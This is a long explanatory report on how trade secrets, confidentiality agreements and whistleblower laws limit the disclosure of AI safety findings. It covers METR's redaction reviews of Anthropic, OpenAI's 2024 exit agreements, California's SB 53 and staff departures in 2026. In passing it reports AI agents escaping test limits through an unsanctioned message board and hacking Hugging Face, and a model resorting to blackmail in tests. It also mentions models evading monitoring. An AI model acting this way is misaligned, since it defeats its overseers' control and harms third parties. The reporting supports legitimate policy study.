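# How trade secrets and confidentiality shape which AI safety findings are disclosed

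## Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and the kinds of safety finding

Trade secret law protects information that a business keeps to itself and that is worth money because rivals do not have it. In artificial intelligence, that can include much of what companies know about the dangers of their products. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Their staff can test unreleased systems and read internal records that outsiders cannot see. Some of what they learn consists of safety findings, which are results bearing on whether an AI system could cause serious harm, or on how to detect or prevent such harm. The public learns of these findings mostly from documents that the companies write themselves. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, a company makes its case for how dangerous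 its models are, sometimes keeping the full version private and publishing a redacted one.

Companies withhold some of these findings, usually calling them "confidential" or "commercially sensitive". They use those labels for trade secrets, which have a fairly exact legal definition, but also for information covered by confidentiality agreements that employees and outside testers have signed, information exempt under disclosure statutes, and information they are simply reluctant to share.

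### What counts as a trade secret

American law has two main definitions of a trade secret, which are nearly identical. The older one is in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the states that a national conference of commissioners approved in 1979 and amended in 1985. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the text with the drafters' comments. The federal definition, which Congress last revised in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is in section 1839 of govinfo's *Title 18*, the federal criminal code. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, divides the federal definition into three elements: secrecy, reasonable measures and economic value. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has much the same three elements.

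Information can be a trade secret only if the people who could profit from it do not already know it and could not easily get it by fair means. The Uniform Act's commentary gives the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the public but well known in the foundry trade, and so is not a secret. By the same reasoning, a way of testing models that every large AI developer already uses is not a trade secret. But two companies that make the same discovery independently can each have trade secret rights in it, so two developers could be withholding the same safety finding without either knowing that the other has it.

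The information must also have economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret. Under the American texts, that value comes from what other people could gain from the information's "disclosure or use". Under a recital in the European directive (part of its explanatory preamble), information has commercial value if losing it unlawfully would probably harm the owner's scientific potential, finances, strategic position or ability to compete. The difference could matter for a finding that is merely embarrassing, such as that a company's model lied to its testers, because a rival could not use it to build anything. A lawyer could still argue that rivals would profit from the disclosure by winning customers, and the European recital makes that argument easier. The argument stretches a rule about know-how to cover bad news, but the wording does not plainly exclude it.

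Finally, the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. Telling staff that it is secret and limiting access to those who need it count as reasonable efforts, and courts do not demand extreme or ruinously expensive precautions. Controlled disclosure to employees and licensees does not end the secrecy, so a developer can let an outside organisation read its internal data under a confidentiality agreement and still claim the data as a trade secret.

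None of these elements greatly limits what can be a trade secret. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the obvious example in AI, but the federal definition also lists methods, techniques, processes and procedures, which can include a procedure for testing a model. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era*, an article for business lawyers, puts "safety guardrails and evaluation frameworks" among the assets best suited to trade secret protection.

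The results of failed experiments can also be trade secrets. An older American rule protected only information in continuous use in a business. The drafters of the Uniform Act dropped that condition, and their comment gives the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work, which a competitor would pay a lot to know. A developer that has spent months learning that a safety technique fails may therefore own a trade secret, and its rivals may spend just as long finding out the same thing.

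In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, argues that even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a capability could be a trade secret, if the company treats it as one and would lose its competitive edge by revealing it. In practice, though, a company can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details, which a competitor could copy directly, than for a general summary, as Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. Often nobody tests the claim until a court hears it, so companies have a strong incentive to treat even doubtful secrets as real.

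### What the law forbids

The owner of a trade secret can sue people who wrongfully acquire, disclose or use it, which American law calls misappropriation. The owner does not have a monopoly on the information. Wrongful acquisition covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. An employee who learned the secret honestly, but under a duty to keep it, misappropriates it by disclosing it without consent. So does a third person who passes it on knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from such a breach. Under the federal statute, a court can order the person to stop and award damages. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court can award a further sum of up to twice those damages.

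Independent discovery is lawful, and so is reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a product obtained fairly. The European directive expressly allows people to study and test a publicly available product unless they are under a valid duty not to. An outside researcher who pays for access to a released model and discovers that it will help plan a cyberattack has generally not taken a trade secret, although the terms of use may forbid the experiment. But the researcher cannot test unreleased models or read the company's training records, and the evidence on many safety questions is in those models and records.

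Trade secret law does not stop an owner from publishing its own secret. The American statutes cover disclosing the secret "of another" without consent, and the European rules also depend on the holder's consent. A developer that publishes its own test results in full breaks none of these laws, but the results permanently lose their secrecy. So when a company says it cannot share a finding because it is a trade secret, it usually means that it is unwilling to give up the secret. The exception is a company that has promised a partner or customer to keep the finding confidential.

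### Silence, contracts and exemptions

The simplest way for a company to keep a finding hidden is to say nothing. If no statute requires disclosure, it doesn't need trade secret law to do this. Calling the finding a trade secret explains why the company wants to stay silent but gives it no additional right to do so.

Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and so do many outside evaluators, the organisations that examine a developer's models or practices. These agreements can cover much more than trade secrets, which must be valuable because rivals do not have them. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, whether or not it had that kind of value. METR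 kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Without that clause, the contract could have prevented readers from learning that anything had been removed.

European trade secret law has an exception for people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest. The exception may not protect someone who discloses a test result showing that a model is dangerous, because the company may have done nothing wrong.

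The last route is through statutes that require disclosure but exempt trade secrets. Hattingh criticized four American state bills from 2025 for letting developers redact whatever they thought necessary to protect their trade secrets, with no procedure for contesting the redactions. Legislatures can write the exemption differently. The European trade secrets directive does not override rules that require disclosure in the public interest. In the United States, however, the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property, so a state that forces their disclosure may face a claim for compensation.

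Showing material to an authority is also different from publishing it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) stresses this distinction in European law, which lets a regulator examine commercially sensitive material but strictly requires it to keep that material from the public. The fear that competitors will copy something is a decent argument against publishing it, but a much weaker one against confidential inspection.

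A new reporting duty would require companies to disclose information they can now lawfully withhold, but it would not release evaluators from their confidentiality agreements. It would also achieve little if it included an exemption that let companies leave the same information out of their reports.

### Why companies withhold findings

Trade secret law protects commercial advantage, and companies give this as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Knowledge about safety can itself be a commercial advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a developer may want corporate customers to see it as "the only safe lab". The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues with people in the self-driving car industry,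 who regarded safety knowledge as private and a competitive edge.

A second motive is information hazard, the risk that publishing true information will help someone do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both motives, saying that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The two overlap more than this suggests. Publishing a research method that would speed up a rival threatens Anthropic's lead, and anyone who thinks that AI is already advancing dangerously fast would see it as a threat to everybody else too. One redaction can therefore serve both purposes, and the company may not have had to decide which mattered more.

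Legal exposure is another reason for developers to withhold safety findings. A regulator or plaintiff may later quote a written finding that a model can help someone build a weapon. Sharing findings can also create legal risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even where the cooperation does demonstrable good.

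The evidence for reputation as a motive is mostly anecdotal. The LessWrong post cites a former policy researcher at OpenAI who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback on research that drew attention to extinction-level risks. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research of that kind, but acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. The post also relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had become wary of papers that might reflect badly on its Gemini models. Publishing such findings can also bring bad press. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that the press had vilified Claude, Anthropic's model, after the company published tests in which it resorted to blackmail.

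Safety research also goes unpublished because writing it up takes time. The post's author thinks that this and similar reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work, so a lack of publication is poor evidence of any motive for withholding a finding. A redaction is better evidence, because somebody wrote the passage and somebody else decided to take it out.

Readers who can see only the redaction might learn most about the reason for it by asking who else the company will show the passage to. A company that fears competitors should be fairly comfortable showing it to a regulator bound to secrecy. One that fears attackers has reason to warn its competitors, who face the same attackers. A company that fears lawsuits would be most reluctant to tell regulators and courts, and one protecting its reputation might talk quite freely to rivals in private but not to the press.

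One such exchange began on 27 November 2026, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the unredacted text. White called the missing material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, its objection was to making the text public. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the company might sincerely fear a leak.

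If a company publishes its good results in detail but calls the same level of detail secret when the results are bad, reputation is the more likely motive. The stated reason for a redaction may also stop applying over time. A commercial secret is no longer secret once competitors learn it, and a weakness in a safeguard becomes less dangerous once the company has repaired it. If the company still withholds the information after that, it needs to give a new reason.

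An outside reader of the full text can judge whether a redaction was material, meaning that it hid something readers of the published version needed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. That statement helps readers judge how much a redaction matters, but it does not explain why the company wanted the redaction.

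### What a rival or an attacker would gain

The case for secrecy varies a lot with the kind of finding.

**Capability results** show what a model can do. They include the results of dangerous capability tests, which measure whether a model can help with serious harm such as building a weapon or breaking into computers. A rival can learn from a score that a goal is reachable, which can be valuable when the model is unreleased, and an attacker can learn which model to try. Neither can learn from the score alone how to reproduce the result.

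**Misbehaviour and incidents** are cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, another committee chair, described the incident in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked the government what reporting requirements applied. A rival mostly gets a warning from an account like this. The exact route into the computers would help an attacker while it remains open. Developers have little commercial reason to hide the event itself, but they have strong reputational and legal motives to do so.

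**Safeguard weaknesses** are the clearest information hazard. Attackers can use a working method for getting past a model's refusals as soon as it is published. Competing developers could use it to check their own defences, so it makes sense to share it with them but not with the public, at least until there is a fix.

**Inspection methods** let people examine a model's reasoning or internal computations, or catch it misbehaving. Publishing them could show an attacker what a monitor misses. A rival could use them to make its own models safer, which is good for everyone else, but might also make those models more capable. According to the LessWrong post, interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, can point to ways of optimising the model. Secrecy does a lot of harm here. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,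 observes that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and reports, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. In Cotra's experience, those documents seldom contain enough detail to be as helpful as they could be.

**The pace of internal progress** means how fast a company's models are improving and how much of the work AI is doing. Evidence about this can reveal research techniques, computing resources and plans that would be valuable to rivals, but it is of little use to someone planning an attack. The pace matters for safety because AI that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to notice problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Commercial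 and public interests conflict most directly over this kind of finding. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up.

### An invented example: one biology test in five parts

Suppose a developer recruits 60 people with no training in biology and asks each to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous procedure. Half can use the company's new model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Experts mark the plans out of 100. The group with the model averages 64 and the other group 41. The records of the test are all kept in one file, but the reasons for keeping them secret differ from part to part.

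| Part of the result | What it contains | Motives that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 64 against 41 | Reputation and legal exposure; commercial advantage if the model is still unreleased |
| Protocol | Who took part, the time allowed, the comparison group, the marking scheme | Commercial advantage if the design is new and cheap to copy; information hazard if the marking scheme shows which steps are hardest |
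| Prompts | The exact tasks and questions, with the model's answers | Information hazard |
| Elicitation method | How the testers drew out the model's best performance | Information hazard and commercial advantage, since the same tricks may improve other work |
| Model details | Size, training data, computing power | Commercial advantage |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts and answers, which a careful company might show only to a government laboratory. Even an evaluator that favours openness may withhold such material. Cotra says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came with a methodology appendix, but that METR did not share its prompts or code. Companies have a good commercial reason to keep model details secret, and those details matter less to someone judging this particular test.

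It is harder to justify hiding the score and the outline of the protocol, which are useful only together. A reader who sees 64 without 41 cannot tell how much the model helped. The elicitation method itself needs to be split, along Hattingh's line between general description and nuts and bolts. If the testers made one careless attempt, or used a version of the model that refused most of the questions, 64 understates the danger. The company could, without giving away a recipe, disclose how many attempts the testers made and whether they had switched off the refusals.

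Suppose the company publishes only one sentence, that the model "does not significantly assist" untrained people, and withholds the rest as confidential. It may have a good reason to withhold much of the file, but readers still cannot find out that "not significantly" meant 23 points.

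## Employees: OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblower laws that followed

The employees who produce a safety finding are the best placed to report it, but they work under confidentiality agreements. In May 2024, a journalist revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign much broader agreements or lose pay they had already earned. The company dropped most of those terms within a week. California passed whistleblower rules for AI developers in 2025, and a series of departures from Anthropic and OpenAI tested those rules in the autumn of 2026.

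### What the exit papers demanded

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) after a period of work. It gave departing employees a release agreement to sign. Kelsey Piper of Vox had seen one, and Willison (2024) reproduced the key passage of her report on 17 May. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

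Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign the exit agreement. He put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

The day after Piper's report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that the company had never used it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). In an apology quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that he had not known about the provision and should have. Piper's second report made his claim of ignorance harder to accept, because Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature doesn't settle what he knew,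 since chief executives sometimes sign documents they have not read closely. Piper also found that in two cases the company had given people seven days to sign.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The main exception was agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Outsiders could not easily check how many people remained bound, because people under such agreements cannot mention them.

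Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is a weak defence, because OpenAI would have no need to take equity from people whom the threat kept quiet. The public knows about Kokotajlo because the threat did not work on him.

### Two ways of silencing someone

A non-disparagement clause can prohibit criticism that a confidentiality clause allows. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer after watching it cut a planned two-week safety test to three days. A confidentiality clause stops her from revealing the schedule, but she can still tell a newspaper, without giving details, that she left because she thinks the company rushes its testing. A non-disparagement clause stops her from saying even that, and would do so even if the company had published the schedule itself.

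With both clauses in force, she can say nothing useful. If she is also barred from mentioning the agreement, readers will take her silence to mean she had no complaint.

Companies usually justify secrecy as a way to keep know-how from rivals. That reasoning supports the confidentiality clause but not the non-disparagement clause, because a rival gains no know-how from hearing that a former employee thinks a company is careless. The non-disparagement clause protects the company's reputation, and a company has to offer employees something in return for signing it. OpenAI offered departing staff the right to keep equity that had already vested.

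Internal pressure also discouraged people at OpenAI from publishing research, and releasing people from their exit agreements did not change that. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on those inside the company who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

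### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower law did not protect them. Sayidali and colleagues explain that whistleblower law covers people who report illegal conduct, and the risks these employees feared "weren't illegal yet".

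California, where OpenAI is based, has a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees who report information to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of law. The statute covers an employee who reports unpaid wages, but it may not cover one who reports that a new model gives good advice on making a pathogen, because training such a model breaks no general law.

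The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies would stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, and would not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth commitment, the only one that seriously threatens trade secrets, was not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed.

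In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments that federal law offers to whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The May reports were about what former staff could tell the public, while this complaint was about whether they could talk to the government.

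### What federal law already protected

The complaint rested on SEC Rule 21F-17, which since 2011 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, or threatening to, breaks the rule. Because the rule covers only securities law, a safety finding qualifies if, for example, it contradicts something the company has told its investors. A finding that a model is dangerous probably does not qualify if the company has told investors nothing on the subject.

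The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains a broader protection, in section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they meet three conditions:

- **Recipient:** they disclose the secret to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
- **Purpose:** they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
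- **Manner:** they do so in confidence. A secret may also go into a court filing if the filing is under seal.

Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out of a worker's contract cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that worker in a trade secret case.

The immunity is strong for someone reporting fraud. It doesn't protect someone reporting a lawful danger, because that disclosure fails the second condition, and telling a journalist fails the first and third as well. The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

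A legislature can widen the immunity without amending it, by making more conduct illegal. For example, if a state prohibits developers from misleading the public about their models' dangers, an employee who sees this happen can report it as a suspected violation of law.

### California's SB 53

California did that in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Act applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of it covers what they must publish and report, and it lets them redact trade secrets, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

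The older section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, such as the company misleading the public or failing to notify the state of a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this protection as the Act's main success.

Only a "covered employee" can safely report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most of those incidents involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. It is unclear how many employees the definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a court could read it to include everyone who works on information security,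 or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, whom developers often use for safety testing. It also does not mention former employees, the group at issue in the OpenAI affair.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control.

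An employee can be mistaken and still be protected, but section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses such a danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Employees need only good faith to use that channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use it properly, lose their anonymity, and have no protection against retaliation because they lacked reasonable cause.

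The statute names four recipients: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and the public are not on the list, so a developer may still enforce a contract against an employee who goes to them, even if the danger is grave. They are left out because a trade secret keeps its legal protection after a confidential report to an official but loses it when a newspaper publishes it. The text that CounselStack reproduces also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before they pass reports on.

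The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act where nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee can therefore lawfully report a risk to an office that can't do much about it or easily make the warning public.

If a developer retaliates, section 1107.1 helps the employee in court. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Shifting the burden of proof helps because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, giving an unrelated reason that she denies. The shift matters more than the penalty, which is at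 most $10,000 per violation. But the executive's objections concerned child safety, and SB 53 would not have helped her unless she had also reported a breach of law.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of the bill protected everyone who worked for a developer, including contractors, as well as its directors and officers, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited this protection to covered employees. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns", though the examples it gives include dropping independent audits. But the version that introduced covered employees also extended the ban on silencing them from large developers to all frontier developers, according to the successive digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53*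 (2025).

Several early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) called the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expected companies to exploit every qualification in court.

Section 1107.1 of SB 53 protects reports of danger from a foreseeable risk and requires only reasonable cause, a much lower standard than proof. Some criticism of the law therefore goes too far. The Public Press classed it as giving no protection before harm occurs, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that employees would need a crystal ball to prove the damage in advance. The requirement of actual harm belongs mostly to the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the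 basis for deciding which employees are covered.

The sponsors defended the result as a compromise over secrecy. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly. He said Encode took seriously the developers' wish to protect their trade secrets and to avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". Non-disparagement clauses serve the second interest, which is unrelated to trade secrets.

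Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. He called the bill a bold step and said it was the first he knew of to protect people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press found older laws that protect such people in aviation, the car industry, railways and Californian health care, and those laws cover contractors as well. New York's general whistleblower law also protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

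### The federal bill

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. According to Luskin, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith, even if they cannot prove that anyone broke a law. The report would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The bill would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits.

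Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the following month, and that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios. In that interview (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), he said he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors,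 but he worried that the race would push it to cut corners later.

The whistleblower laws had almost no bearing on Coxon's warning. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public, and he was not reporting a violation. He did not need immunity for disclosing trade secrets because he disclosed none, which critics held against him. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist quoted by Fortune (2026), said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either Anthropic or OpenAI, since he revealed no non-public information about their practices. A confidentiality duty produces this kind of warning. A researcher who keeps to it can tell people that he is frightened but cannot give them the evidence, and they then complain that he has none. But Coxon may have had no specific finding to report, as his remarks to Axios suggest.

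A non-disparagement clause would have covered his post. The public knows little about what he signed at Anthropic, so it is unclear whether he was free to speak or took a risk. He had no vested Anthropic equity to lose, but he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. OpenAI's May 2024 promise not to cancel vested units therefore mattered to him when he criticised the whole industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two current employees who lead safety teams at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

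David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is a better test because he had presumably seen a lot of material that stayed out of the company's safety reports. He had led the writing of those reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and repairing the problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

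His reported criticisms concern method and culture, which he could discuss without disclosing the files. Under the exit terms of early 2024, he could have lost his equity for publishing the essay, but the terms he left under are not publicly known. If he had known that one of his reports misled readers about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would have protected him, while he was an employee, for telling the Attorney General, but not for telling readers of The Atlantic.

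### The companies' case, and three dismissals

Developers have good reasons to bind their staff to secrecy. Trade secret rights depend on reasonable efforts to keep information secret, and confidentiality agreements are the most common of these. Researchers also move between rivals. Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. An employee who leaks a finding may misjudge how useful it is to an attacker. And a company that cannot trust its staff with sensitive results will share those results with fewer people, which harms safety work.

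OpenAI relied on that last argument in the autumn of 2026, when it fired Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not disclosed what the information was.

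The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he told people afterwards that OpenAI's spoken reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR. The researchers write that internal policies were still "being developed in real time" during METR's investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had asked the IT department to remove, and says she reported it within minutes.

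Outsiders cannot tell who is right, since they have seen neither the policies nor the evidence. The whistleblower laws would probably not resolve the dispute. METR is not an authority or a supervisor, so SB 53 does not protect what an employee tells it, even when talking to METR is part of the employee's job.

The letter also gives a reason for confidentiality. The three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and say the leak undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such techniques. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for a right to publish.

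## Outside evaluators: METR's reviews of Anthropic and what was redacted

One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been its technical contact with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside evaluator that sees confidential material. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, and they give it access to models and free tokens (units of model use). It has no legal power to demand anything from them, so what it can see and repeat depends on what each company agrees to.

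### Early work and the GPT-5 evaluation

METR did its early work on companies' models under NDA and had no right to disclose what it found. It later said it had also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

METR still promises companies a good deal of secrecy. Under a policy it described in February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Researchers give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when talking to someone who knows which model they mean. Only the people working on an evaluation can read the model's output. METR warns its staff that admitting they lack access to something can reveal information. Staff may comment on developers based only on public information, and must leave sweeping judgments to METR's official statements.

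These habits make it safer for a company to share its files with METR. They also prevent METR's staff from casually correcting a false impression when what they know is confidential, so the public depends almost entirely on the official reports.

In the summer of 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's new model GPT-5, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. OpenAI had answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model and the testing. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later said the published evaluation left out details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

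Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought company review was reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. He is probably right about the conclusions, but a redaction can make a conclusion harder to check without changing it. METR trusted its results partly because of OpenAI's answers, and readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had been asked or had promised.

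### Four criteria and five redactions

In October 2025, METR publicly assessed the redactions Anthropic had made to its own report on the sabotage risk from two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic judged the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts with and without the redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

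Early in 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, it assessed the redactions by the same four criteria it had used for the pilot:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much of it.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reason the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
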